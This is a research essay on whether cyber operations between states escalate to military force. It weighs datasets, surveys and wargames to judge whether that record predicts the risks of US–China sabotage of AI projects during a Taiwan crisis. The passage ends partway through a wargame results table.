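# Do cyber operations escalate? The evidence, and whether it holds for US–China sabotage of AI projects during a Taiwan crisis

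## What is being asked: cyber attacks, escalation and sabotage of rival AI projects

A cyber operation is a state's use of computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage another state's systems. Governments have carried out these operations for decades, and for much of that time officials and scholars have argued over whether one could start a war. Leon Panetta, as director of the CIA, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". The political scientist Thomas Rid took the opposite view in a 2012 article, "Cyber War Will Not Take Place". *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* (2026) reviews that dispute and the later evidence that cyber operations escalate less than the early warnings predicted. States have hacked banks, hospitals, power grids and a uranium enrichment plant, and their victims have almost never responded with military force.

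Some analysts expect artificial intelligence (AI) to give whichever country leads in it a large and lasting advantage, and they have begun to ask whether the United States or China might sabotage the other's most important AI projects. AI sabotage here means action to slow, degrade or disable a rival's development of advanced AI, by cyber means unless stated otherwise. The argument that it would be fairly safe is that states have not answered past cyber operations with force, so another cyber operation, this time against AI projects, would probably not start a war. This argument works only if the past cases are a sound reference class, meaning that they are similar enough to the new case to predict its outcome.

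### The inference in a policy report

Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS published his report *Superpowers and AGI* in August 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, generally means AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without forecasting when or whether it will arrive. It then examines the choices facing Washington and Beijing in four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it.

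Stokes writes that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems, either by physical infiltration or by cyberattack. Cyberattacks for this purpose "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*), because cyberattacks below the threshold of war are already "to some extent considered normal state behavior" (reprinted in Mark 2026, *A former Obama official is now talking about bombing Chinese data centers*).

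This claim is hedged. "Large-scale" leaves room for smaller retaliation, such as a counter-hack or a limited strike, and "to some extent" means that the custom has limits. The custom also grew out of operations against other kinds of target, so it is an open question whether a government would extend it to an AI project it was relying on for its future power.

Stokes treats physical attack differently. Conventional munitions could destroy a data centre, but bombing one would cross a major threshold that neither country has yet crossed with the other. The CNAS report does not call for a cyberattack now, but recommends a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might step in to block a Chinese AGI. It also recommends preparations to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and diplomatic channels with Beijing. (Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May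 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.) Stokes also doubts that AGI would automatically make its owner dominant, because a state would first have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, which could sometimes prove unworkable.

The Chinese news site Guancha (2026), in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心*, called the proposal reckless in the extreme and wrote that competition in technology is no reason to declare war. It also quoted an American arms analyst, William Hartung, who warned that strikes on Chinese data centres could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. Most of the anger was about bombing, but the commentary also condemned threats of "military strikes" and "espionage activities" in a single sentence, without singling out the covert option as tolerable. A news site's commentary is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond,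 but it gives some reason to doubt that both sides draw the line where Stokes does.

Others have made the same argument about other targets. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that neither Stuxnet, the American and Israeli code that damaged Iran's nuclear plant, nor the ransomware attack on the US Colonial Pipeline led to a particularly menacing crisis, much less war. The pipeline case is a poor comparison because a criminal gang carried out that attack for money. A Hoover Institution commentary on Russia's war in Ukraine argues that a Russian cyberattack would be unlikely to pull the United States into the war, because the American public regards cyberattacks as closer to economic sanctions than to bombs.

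### Spying, disruption and destruction

The word "cyberattack" covers very different acts. Cyber espionage copies information and leaves the victim's systems running. If a spy service steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, the laboratory loses its lead but nothing else. Cyber disruption temporarily stops or degrades a system. Cyber destruction does lasting damage to data or machinery. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) gives examples of the more harmful kinds: North Korea's WannaCry disrupted Britain's National Health Service, Russia took down part of Ukraine's power grid in winter, and Stuxnet caused physical destruction.

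AI sabotage does not fit neatly among these. Suppose hackers corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces a model, so that the model performs badly. No machine breaks and nobody dies, but the victim loses time in a race that a few months may decide. International lawyers often use a "scale and effects" test, under which a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects compare with those of a physical operation that would be one. *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* attributes the test to the legal scholar Michael Schmitt and to the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a handbook on how existing law applies to cyber operations. A ruined training run is hard to classify under this test because the loss might equal that of a bombed laboratory, with no visible damage.

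Espionage and sabotage also begin the same way. Whether intruders want to read a laboratory's files or destroy them later, they have to break in, learn the network and keep their access. Entering and mapping a network in advance to allow a later attack is called preparation of the environment. A defender who discovers an intruder often cannot tell this preparation from ordinary spying.

### Two meanings of escalation

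Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. A government can therefore escalate by crossing a line that only its opponent sees. Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. It is inadvertent when a government acts on purpose but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory. For example, an attacker might regard a hack against a laboratory as routine, while the victim regards the laboratory as vital to its survival. Escalation is accidental when an act has effects that those who ordered it did not intend, as when malware aimed at a data centre spreads to the surrounding city's power grid.

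Much of the disagreement over cyber operations comes from using "escalation" to mean two different things. One is a rising spiral of hostile acts within cyberspace, and in this sense Healey and Jervis find reason to repeat a description of cyber conflict as perhaps "the most escalatory kind of conflict that humanity has ever come across". The other is crossing from hacking into death and major destruction, and in 2020 they wrote only that states were getting closer to that.

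The inference about AI sabotage is about whether hacking leads to kinetic force, meaning missiles, bombs or armed raids. Someone can accept that states are hacking each other more and more harshly and still think this won't lead to war. Some even argue that hacking can calm a crisis. War on the Rocks gives the example of the confrontation between the United States and Iran in June 2019. After Iran attacked several oil tankers and shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute because he feared that casualties would escalate the conflict further. He allowed a nonlethal disruption of Iranian computer systems instead. Iran's supreme leader then blocked any large, direct retaliation.

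The episode shows that a government can hack instead of bombing, but it is less clear whether it shows that hacking is safe in itself. Iran had just shot down a drone and had reason to expect something worse than a hack. A government that found its main AI project sabotaged outside a crisis would have no expected air strike to compare the sabotage with.

### Three routes to war

Retaliation is the route to escalation most people have in mind. The victim discovers the sabotage, works out who did it (attribution, which may or may not be public) and responds with force. Most of the research concerns this route, including the datasets that count how states have responded to past operations.

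The attacker could also be the one to escalate to war, because its hacking may fail or work for only a few weeks. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, observes that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations with confidence and to assemble the experts that a sophisticated attack at scale requires. As a result, cyber operations have rarely had broad and sustained strategic effects. A government that hacked a rival's AI project because it could not let the rival finish would still have that motive after the hack failed, and physical strikes would be the obvious next step. Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Because the attacker is the one escalating in this case, the victim's restraint would not prevent it, and the fact that victims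 have seldom retaliated is little evidence of how likely it is.

Finally, either side may misread an intrusion. *The Cyber Gap* (Ferren, Segal and Doshi, 2026) describes a Chinese hacking apparatus that serves both to gain leverage in peacetime and to wreak havoc during conflict. If the same access serves both purposes, the victim cannot tell from discovering it which one Beijing intends. A July 2026 tabletop exercise, described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, put a bipartisan group of members from two US House committees in roughly this position. They played Washington, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The scenario opened in the summer of 2027, with Chinese forces effectively quarantining Taiwan and American intelligence detecting preparations for cyberattack. An intrusion into an AI company's network at such a moment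 might be theft, a warning or the first attack of a war. The attacker can misjudge too, for instance by taking the victim's silence for acceptance and trying something bolder.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal about AI sabotage came in 2025 from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states hold back from aggressive bids for sole dominance in AI because they expect rivals to sabotage any such project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offered MAIM as a description of the current situation as well as a policy, arguing that the leading AI powers are already in this position because AI projects are relatively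 easy to sabotage.

The argument that states would sabotage rival AI projects starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A state that built it and kept control of it might be able to dominate all the others, and if that state lost control, everyone's survival would be at risk. Both outcomes are bad for its rivals, so they have a motive to strike while they still can. Such an attack would be preventive, meaning that a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker relative to its opponent later.

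Hendrycks and his co-authors set out the means as a ladder:

- Espionage comes at the bottom. Intelligence agencies learn what the rival is building and where.
- Covert sabotage follows. Insiders tamper with model weights, training data or chip factories, or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the model turns out mediocre.
- Overt cyberattacks give up concealment. They might hit a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
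- Physical attack on data centres comes next, although the three authors think it is probably unnecessary.
- Beyond that lie broader hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

MAIM depends on the inference about cyber operations more than it may seem. If the lower rungs of the escalation ladder carry little risk of war, a state can readily carry out its threat, and its rival has good reason to believe it will. If even covert sabotage might provoke missile strikes, each government may doubt that the other would dare, so the threat would deter less and be far more dangerous to carry out.

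Rivals must also see the danger in time. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that China will probably be able to notice and respond if AI takes months or years to advance to superintelligence, but that a breakthrough in algorithms could take it by surprise. One objection to MAIM is that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, in which case the country that is behind has less to fear.

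### Why Taiwan matters

China claims Taiwan as its own territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells the island weapons and leaves open whether it would fight to defend it. Both countries' armed forces prepare for a war over Taiwan. The island is the most likely place for a militarized crisis between them, meaning a confrontation with vital interests at stake, little time to decide and a sharply raised chance of war. The chipmaker TSMC also produces most of the world's advanced AI chips there. A quarantine of Taiwan would therefore severely restrict the supply of chips on which American AI companies depend, even if Beijing imposed it for reasons unrelated to AI. Leaders in Washington might well see the quarantine and a hacked data centre as parts of one campaign. Leaders in Beijing could draw a similar conclusion if they found American code in a Chinese laboratory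 that same week.

### Two conditions that may break the inference

One reason the inference from past cyber operations to sabotage of AI projects may fail is the value of the target. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to a belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. Even if the belief is false, a government that holds it has a strong reason to sabotage its rival's project, and a rival that shares it has an equally strong reason to fight for that project. If Stokes is right that AGI does not automatically convert into power, and both governments come to think so, the risk of retaliation falls, but so does the reason to attack.

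The other condition is a crisis. In calm times, a victim can investigate for months, retaliate in kind or say nothing. With forces on alert over Taiwan, the victim may see waiting as dangerous. Either condition could matter without the other, and AI sabotage during a Taiwan crisis would meet both.

Whether past cyber operations are a good guide to AI sabotage depends on why they have stayed below the threshold of force. On the restraint view, leaders can let hacking pass because its effects are usually hidden, reversible and bloodless. If so, AI sabotage would also carry fairly little risk of escalation, even against a prized target.

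Those who see cyber conflict as an intelligence contest give a different reason. They regard it as rivalry over secrets and covert advantage rather than a test of military strength, and think states tolerate hacking much as they tolerate spies. Stealing a model's weights would easily fit that pattern, but sabotaging the project might not, so the forecast depends on whether the victim would still see the attack as part of the contest.

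Healey and Jervis argue that optimists and pessimists have each described some of the mechanisms at work, and that researchers should ask how cyber capabilities lead to escalation under particular geopolitical conditions, "from relative peace to impending war". If they are right, a record drawn mostly from relative peace is a poor guide to what would happen in a Taiwan crisis.

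## The record: states have rarely answered cyber operations with force

As far as the public record shows, no state retaliated with missiles, bombs or armed raids for any of three major cyber operations. The NotPetya malware of 2017 cost companies worldwide an estimated $10 billion. Chinese hackers stole the personal records of more than 20 million American federal employees and contractors, a theft that came to light in 2015. In December 2015, a cyberattack attributed to Russia cut off power to 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours.

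Borghard and Lonergan (2019) write in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* that most cyber exchanges between rival states have been limited, staying at nuisance level and below the threshold of force. They ask why escalation has not happened yet if cyberspace is as prone to it as pessimists claim.

Researchers have tried to record every known cyber operation of a certain kind and then looked at what the victims did. This is better evidence than a list of famous hacks, which can't settle the question because examples could be picked to support either side.

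### How the main dataset works

The best-known count is the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Dispute Dataset (DCID), which the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness first published in 2014 and later expanded with Benjamin Jensen and others. Each entry concerns a pair of states, or "dyad". The dataset includes only rivals, meaning states with a recent history of hostility, which Valeriano and Maness took from two older lists of rivalries. They explain in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* (2018) that they lacked the resources to cover every state and expected rivals to be the most likely to use cyber weapons against each other.

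The dataset includes only operations that a government carried out or approved, and only those aimed at government bodies or at private organisations that matter to the state, such as power companies and defence contractors. The coders need at least two verifiable sources that attribute the operation to a particular state, such as an intelligence report and a security firm's forensic analysis. They wait at least a year before coding an operation, since attribution can take months. Three other coders checked the results, and fifteen military officers reviewed the more subjective judgements in an early version. A single entry can cover a lot of activity, as with Stuxnet, which counts as one incident.

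Each incident gets a severity score from 1, for something like probing a network, to 10, for mass death as a direct result of the operation. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* announced version 2.0 of the dataset in October 2022. That version contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Espionage makes up 61% of them, simple disruption 28%, and "degradation", the more serious attempts to damage a target's systems, 10.7%. A few incidents score 5 or 6, and none scores higher.

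The dataset therefore has no cases in the top four steps of the scale, which imply sustained national damage and deaths, and no evidence about how a state would respond to an attack that severe. The scale also measures damage rather than strategic loss. A ruined AI training run would probably score below 7 because nobody would die, even if the victim thought the attack had lost it the AI race.

### How victims responded

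"The Myth of Cyber Offense", a 2019 Cato Institute paper by Valeriano and Jensen, examines 272 operations from 2000 to 2016, drawn from an unfinished version of the dataset, and records each victim's most severe cyber response within one year. Only 89 operations (33%) drew a cyber response. In 54 of those 89 cases the response was low-level, such as defacing a website or briefly flooding it with traffic, and no response scored above 6 for severity.

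Victims that did retaliate usually stayed close to the level of the original attack. *Cyber Strategy* (Valeriano, Jensen and Maness, 2018), which covers 2000 to 2014, describes most of these exchanges as tit for tat, "within one step of the original incident" (quoted by Borghard and Lonergan). On this pattern, any response to a level-4 operation would fall between levels 3 and 5.

Of the 35 stronger responses in the Cato paper, 25 were part of American efforts to counter repeated Russian and Chinese hacking. American operators tended to wait inside the adversary's networks, gather intelligence and then strike at a specific threat. The United States and China have thus already traded fairly serious hacks without either using force. This is encouraging because it involves the same two countries, but Valeriano and Maness describe most American attacks on China as attempts to make Chinese spying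 harder. Disrupting espionage is very different from wrecking a project that a government thinks will decide its future.

These figures cover only cyber responses. Valeriano and Jensen acknowledge in their Cato Institute paper that victims may have answered by other means, such as sanctions or indictments. After Iran's destructive cyberattack on Albania in 2022, for instance, the Albanian government considered invoking Article 5, NATO's mutual-defence clause, and then expelled Iran's diplomats. The claim that states do not answer hacking with force therefore rests on public history rather than on these counts. It is still reasonable, because air strikes are hard to hide, but it requires a judgement about motive. Russia invaded Ukraine after years of hacking in both directions, and scholars do not treat the invasion as a reply to Ukrainian hackers.

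Mauslein's 2014 doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on International Cyber Threats*, is less reassuring. Its statistical analysis found that a state that loses information to hackers may respond with a low-level threat or militarized action. The results also suggested that such theft makes full-scale war less likely, because each side then knows more about the other and can more easily reach a bargain.

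Hacking may also go unanswered because it achieves little. Only 2.8% of the incidents in version 2.0 produced a concession from the target. In the article presenting that version, Maness, Valeriano, Hedgecock and colleagues conclude that people tend to exaggerate the use and impact of cyber operations. If the weakness of the attacks partly explains victims' restraint, they might show less of it after an attack that worked.

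### Newer counts

EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, from a European research consortium, lists 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, about eight times as many as DCID. It draws on more than 220 sources and is not limited to incidents between pairs of rival states. Many of the extra incidents, such as attacks by criminals, were never likely to start a war, so the larger count is weaker evidence of restraint than its size suggests.

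*Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath, August 2026) appears at first to contradict the finding of restraint. It labels 33 of 54 publicly documented campaigns from 2007 to 2025 as escalatory. The rule is based on a campaign's operational impact, its ties to a state, its link to a crisis and whether the attackers kept it up over time. Two coders applied the rule separately and almost always agreed.

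The disagreement is mostly about how to define escalation. Arfaoui and colleagues count escalation below the level of armed conflict, which they say is why they find more of it than scholars who look for military crises or war. The figure of 33 out of 54 also doesn't measure how often hacking escalates, because the campaigns that get publicly documented are probably the more dramatic ones.

### Hacking in the middle of a war

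In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017) studied hacking between enemies already at war in eastern Ukraine. They collected 1,841 cyber attacks and 26,289 violent events, nearly all from 2014 to early 2016. They kept only events that more than one source had reported. Most of the cyber attacks were minor, such as flooding websites with traffic or hijacking security cameras.

They turned these events into four daily series: violence by pro-government forces, violence by pro-Russian rebels, and cyber attacks by each side. They then used vector autoregression, a method that predicts each series from the recent past of all four, while controlling for elections, ceasefires and holidays. A burst of cyber attacks by one side should predict more violence from the other over the following days if hacking provoked violence, and less if it coerced the enemy.

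Kostyuk and Zhukov found neither effect, though physical attacks did provoke physical attacks. When rebel violence surged, government violence rose and peaked about two days later, and the rebels reacted to government surges immediately. After 30 days, shocks to government violence explained 12% of the variation in rebel violence, and shocks to rebel violence explained 7% of the variation in government violence. Cyber attacks explained at most 2% of the variation in either. The hackers did not respond to each other either. Kostyuk and Zhukov found similar results in Syria's civil war, using data on 682 cyber attacks and 9,282 violent events between 2011 and 2016.

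This is good evidence that minor hacking does not make an existing war more violent. It can't show whether hacking would start a war, because the wars in both countries were already under way. Kostyuk and Zhukov also caution that the pattern may differ when major powers use cyber attacks against their peers, and no wartime data exist for that situation.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a tougher test, because Russia is one of the world's most capable hacking states. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Kostyuk and Gartzke, 2022) covers roughly the first four months. In the weeks before the invasion, hackers defaced 70 Ukrainian websites and disrupted the country's largest commercial bank. On the day Russian troops crossed the border, an attack on the Viasat satellite network cut internet service in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In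 late March, another attack reduced connectivity at Ukrtelecom, the national telecoms provider, to 13% of its pre-war level. The company recovered quickly, and none of these attacks had much effect on the fighting.

Kostyuk and Gartzke had reached a similar result in a statistical study of rival states between 2000 and 2010, which found that cyber and conventional operations mostly ran independently. They say this is because armies struggle to time hacks to match events on the ground, and because the two tools serve different purposes. Hacking is good for obtaining and spreading information, while taking territory requires troops. They also think it unlikely that Russia was saving its best cyber weapons, because it had every reason to use them in the disastrous opening weeks of its invasion of Ukraine.

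The Viasat attack, the part of this episode most relevant to escalation, spilled over into NATO countries at the start of a major European war and knocked thousands of German wind turbines offline. The German government called this "cyber collateral damage", and no NATO member responded with force. The earlier hacks are less reassuring because Russia invaded within weeks. According to Kostyuk and Gartzke, informed observers had taken those hacks as a sign that Moscow was more serious about cyber aggression than about an invasion. The hacking didn't cause the war, but a government that finds similar intrusions in its networks now has a precedent for treating them as a warning.

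### Two air strikes on hackers

Governments are known to have responded to hacking with airstrikes twice. In August 2015 an American drone strike in Raqqa, Syria, killed Junaid Hussain, a British hacker working for Islamic State who had helped publish the personal details of American military personnel. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's cyber operatives. Israel said it had already stopped their attempted cyberattack.

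Neither strike set off a wider conflict, but as Borghard and Lonergan point out, the targets were not states and had little capacity to escalate. Both strikes also came during fighting that was already under way. The United States had been bombing Islamic State for a year, and Israel struck during a weekend of heavy rocket fire from Gaza.

The strikes are therefore weak evidence of what Washington or Beijing would do to the other. But they do rule out one explanation of restraint, that governments consider bombing an inherently unacceptable response to hacking. The United States and Israel were willing to bomb when doing so had almost no additional consequences for them. Bombing a nuclear power would have severe consequences, which may be why states hold back.

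### Why a victim might hold back

Borghard and Lonergan offer four reasons why cyber operations make poor tools of escalation. They present them as hypotheses for others to test.

A victim that wants to hack back may have no usable cyberattack ready. An air force can drop the same bomb on a hangar or a factory, but malware often works against only one kind of system. Hackers also need access to that system, which they can lose when its owner installs an update. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that American cyber capabilities "rarely last 6 months". States do prepare access in advance, but the target may discover it before a crisis begins, and an exchange of attacks would soon use it up. Borghard and Lonergan think the resulting delays give leaders time to calm down and talk.

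Even a well-prepared response may do little damage. When they wrote, reportedly no one had died as a direct result of a cyberattack. As an example of a bad case, they use Hurricane Sandy, which left more than 8.5 million people without power in 2012. The extended outages killed about 50. They reason that a cyberattack causing a blackout of the same size and length might kill a similar number, far fewer than a limited military strike could.

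Hacking back also gives the other side a chance to study the tool used and close the gap it exploited. The agency may then lose a source of intelligence it spent years building, so officials have to weigh retaliation against that possible loss.

Finally, a victim has few suitable military options. Bombing looks out of proportion to a hack that killed nobody, and the public is less likely to demand it.

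Most of this explains why victims don't escalate by hacking. It gives no reason to expect less military force, and could even be a reason to expect more, since a government that is determined to respond but has no cyber weapon ready may use missiles instead. Borghard and Lonergan warn that the main danger arises when the stakes are high and at least one side wants to escalate, because that side may lack cyber options and turn to force. They expect this to be rare because a single cyber incident will seldom do the victim enough harm. Their case for restraint after AI sabotage therefore depends on how large a loss the victim thinks it has suffered.

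### What zero cases can prove

Suppose every cyber operation between states has the same probability *p* of provoking a military response, and that the operations are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no military response in *N* operations is then (1 − *p*)^*N*. To find the highest risk that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, set that chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

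*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*)

When *N* is large, the answer is close to 3/*N*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Operations with no military response | Upper bound on the risk per operation |
|---|---|
| 433 (every incident in DCID version 2.0) | 0.7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 46 (roughly the number of degradation incidents) | 6% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 1 | 95% |

These figures are upper bounds, and the true risk could be much lower. Five operations without a military response are compatible with a risk of 40%, but also with a risk of one in a thousand. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to get a single best guess. It adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the record, which gives a risk of 1 in 7 for five operations and about 1 in 400 for 433.

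The result depends mostly on which operations should be counted. All 433 are relevant if the theft of emails from a foreign ministry is a good guide to AI sabotage. If only damaging attacks on projects that the victim considered vital are relevant, there are a handful of cases at most, with Stuxnet the most obvious. The absence of a forceful response in so few cases does little to rule one out after AI sabotage.

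A small risk per operation can also add up. If each operation has a 1% chance of provoking a military response, fifty independent operations have a 39% chance of provoking at least one. This matters for MAIM because a state that wanted to keep a rival from finishing its project would probably have to sabotage it repeatedly.

### The same governments, again and again

The calculation assumes that the operations are independent, but they are not. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the United States are the most active states in DCID, and China and the United States are the most frequent pair. If leaders in Washington have decided not to respond to espionage with force, a hundred unanswered thefts mostly reflect that one decision and are not a hundred independent observations.

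Statisticians correct for this by estimating an effective sample size, roughly *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *m* is the average number of incidents per pair of states and *r* is the correlation between incidents within a pair. If, for illustration, the 433 incidents came from 30 pairs and the correlation was 0.5, they would count as about 56 independent cases, and the upper bound would rise from 0.7% to about 5%.

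The cases could also be correlated across all pairs of states. If states hold back because they share an understanding that hacking is not war, every case depends on that understanding, and the dataset would contain no precedent for an operation that broke it.

### Incidents nobody reported

Critics of cyber datasets often say that the known incidents are only a small fraction of the total. Valeriano and Maness reply that researchers should have a representative sample after a year or more, because officials leak and security firms publish detailed reports to advertise their skill. They add that an attack that fails without anyone noticing can hardly cause a crisis.

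Adding the incidents missing from the record would probably make cyber operations look even less likely to provoke military force. Hacks can stay secret for decades, while bombings usually become public, so the missing incidents are mostly ones that drew no military response. Sabotage that the victim never discovered should not count, however, because it is no evidence of how victims respond to sabotage they discover.

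The sample may not be representative. Between versions 1.5 and 2.0 of the dataset, total incidents rose by 63%, from 266 to 433, but incidents at severity level 4 rose by 117%, to 115. Some of this growth comes from four additional years of data, so it is unclear how much version 1.5 had missed. It may still have undercounted the more serious operations, which are the ones most like AI sabotage. Version 2.0 still contains nothing above level 6.

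### Operations that governments never launched

A more serious problem is that governments tend to choose operations they expect to get away with. Suppose a government has a hundred possible operations, of which ninety carry almost no risk of war and ten carry a 30% risk. If it launches only the ninety, the record will show no wars. A later government that looked at that record and launched one of the other ten would still face a 30% risk.

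There is direct evidence of this screening. In 2012 President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20, which required several agencies to review offensive cyber operations. According to the Cato Institute paper, the directive also sought to keep the operations' effects nonlethal and limited. The United States also prepared a plan called Nitro Zeus to hack and disrupt vital parts of Iran's infrastructure, but never carried it out. Mauslein suggests that rivals may avoid serious cyber operations against each other because they fear escalation.

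Valeriano and Maness acknowledge that selection effects limit what anyone can conclude from their data. They also attribute restraint more to attackers than to victims, arguing that states avoid the harshest operations because cyber weapons achieve little, can rebound on the attacker and can be copied by the target. If they are right, the lack of escalation shows that attackers have been careful, but it is much weaker evidence of how much a victim would tolerate from an attacker that wasn't.

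The inference could still hold if leaders screened AI sabotage in the same way and approved only operations that looked safe. They plausibly would for quiet interference in peacetime, but a government that believed its rival was months away from permanent dominance would be less likely to, because it would have a reason to accept risks that earlier leaders refused.

Scholars who agree about the record have drawn opposite lessons from it. Borghard and Lonergan conclude that the United States can confront adversaries more assertively in cyberspace without inevitably causing dangerous escalation. Valeriano and Jensen, who helped build the dataset, use it in their Cato Institute paper to argue for restraint. They warn that a more aggressive American policy could make escalation more likely, because rivals would start to treat every intrusion, including ordinary spying, as preparation for an attack.

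President Trump loosened the rules for offensive operations in August 2018, and version 2.0 of the dataset covers the two years that followed. No incident in those years scored above 6, which slightly supports Borghard and Lonergan. But the best-known American operation of the period only knocked a Russian troll farm offline around the 2018 midterm elections, which gave Russia little reason to risk a war.

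## What surveys and wargames show about retaliation

Victims may show restraint because they tolerate hacking, or because attackers launch only the operations they expect victims to tolerate. The historical record can't separate these explanations. In a survey or wargame, researchers choose the attack, so they can describe a hack that kills thousands, place it in a crisis and change one detail at a time. The results broadly agree with the historical record. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) reports that observational and experimental studies up to then had found little correlation between cyber attacks and escalation. The obvious weakness of such experiments is that participants have nothing at stake, and few have ever advised a president.

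### Cyber attacks and bombs with the same effect

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed almost 1,100 US citizens to find out whether Americans care more about how an attack is carried out or what effects it has. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour market, and published the full study in 2019. Each person read about one attack on American infrastructure. Schneider (2018) describes nine scenarios involving a power plant, each pairing a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack with an effect such as economic damage or loss of life.

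In a survey that Kreps and Schneider describe in Good Authority, a political science site, 55% of respondents supported air strikes in response to a hypothetical conventional attack that killed thousands of Americans, compared with 62% for a nuclear attack and 42% for a cyber attack. If the survey's nine groups were equal in size, each had about 120 people, and each percentage could be off by nine points either way. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that support is lower after a cyber attack than it is of how much lower.

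Kreps and Schneider suggest several reasons for this restraint. People may be unable to picture a cyber attack on the scale of 9/11, since none has happened. The culprit is also harder to identify, deaths from a failed power grid come days later, and there are no bombs or bullets to inspire fear. If people hold back mainly because they can't imagine such an attack, their restraint might not survive the first deadly one. The 42% who favoured bombing another country over a cyber attack are also still a large minority.

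Hedgecock and Sukin's *Responding to Uncertainty* treats the reason people tolerate cyberattacks more than conventional ones as unsettled, because people have similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism. It emphasises covertness instead. Most hacks are secret, unlike most bombings, so comparing the two partly means comparing a hidden attack with an open one. If secrecy explains much of the gap, a state publicly caught sabotaging an AI project would meet less tolerance than hackers usually do.

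### Deaths, money and doubt about the culprit

Public support for retaliation depends heavily on whether a cyber attack kills people. Kreps and Das's *Warring from the virtual to the real* found that American deaths sharply raised support for air strikes after a cyber attack, while bipartisan agreement about who was responsible raised it by less. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021), an experiment in several countries, found strong support for retaliation only when the attack was lethal.

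Corrupting a training run would probably kill nobody, so on these findings a president would struggle to win public support for air strikes in response. But large economic losses may have some of the same effect as deaths. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies many features of an imaginary attack to estimate the effect of each. Americans generally backed retaliation in kind, but wanted harsher measures as the harm grew. Billions of dollars in economic damage drew the same retaliation as several deaths, according to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022). A company that lost a major training run and months of its lead could plausibly put its losses in the billions.

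Leal and Musgrave also found that the type of target and the attacker's motive mattered less than the attack itself. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that the American public would not treat an attack on an AI laboratory as exceptional. Officials might do so if they believed that the laboratory's work would decide the country's future.

In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler found that support for retaliation fell as certainty about the culprit fell, and that the size of the drop depended on which country was suspected. They asked 2,025 Americans to choose between responses to hypothetical attacks. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) gives an example in which intelligence agencies are 70% certain that China carried out one attack and 40% certain that Britain carried out another. If Americans demand less proof against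 a country they already distrust, doubt would protect China less than it would protect most other countries, and probably less still during a confrontation over Taiwan.

### A crisis between Green and Purple

In these surveys, people reacted to a single attack. Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, who both worked on the main dataset of cyber incidents, instead asked what people would do in a crisis between two nuclear powers, called Green and Purple. They gave 400 participants packets that imitated briefing papers for the US National Security Council. The participants included 213 politics students, 100 members of the military and 40 government officials who worked on foreign policy. Nearly three-quarters were American.

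Jensen and Valeriano randomly divided the participants into four groups of 100. Two groups could respond with cyber operations and two could not. Within each pair, one group believed the rival was using cyber operations in the crisis and the other believed it wasn't. Participants first said whether they wanted to de-escalate, respond in proportion or escalate; a few were undecided. They then recommended three actions from a list of diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. Jensen and Valeriano had scored each option for escalation, and they counted the participants whose three choices had an above-average total score.

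| Group of 100 | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate | Above-average coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival hacking, cyber options | 41 | 51 | 5 | 29 |
| Rival hacking, no cyber options | 44 | 46 | 3 | 48 |
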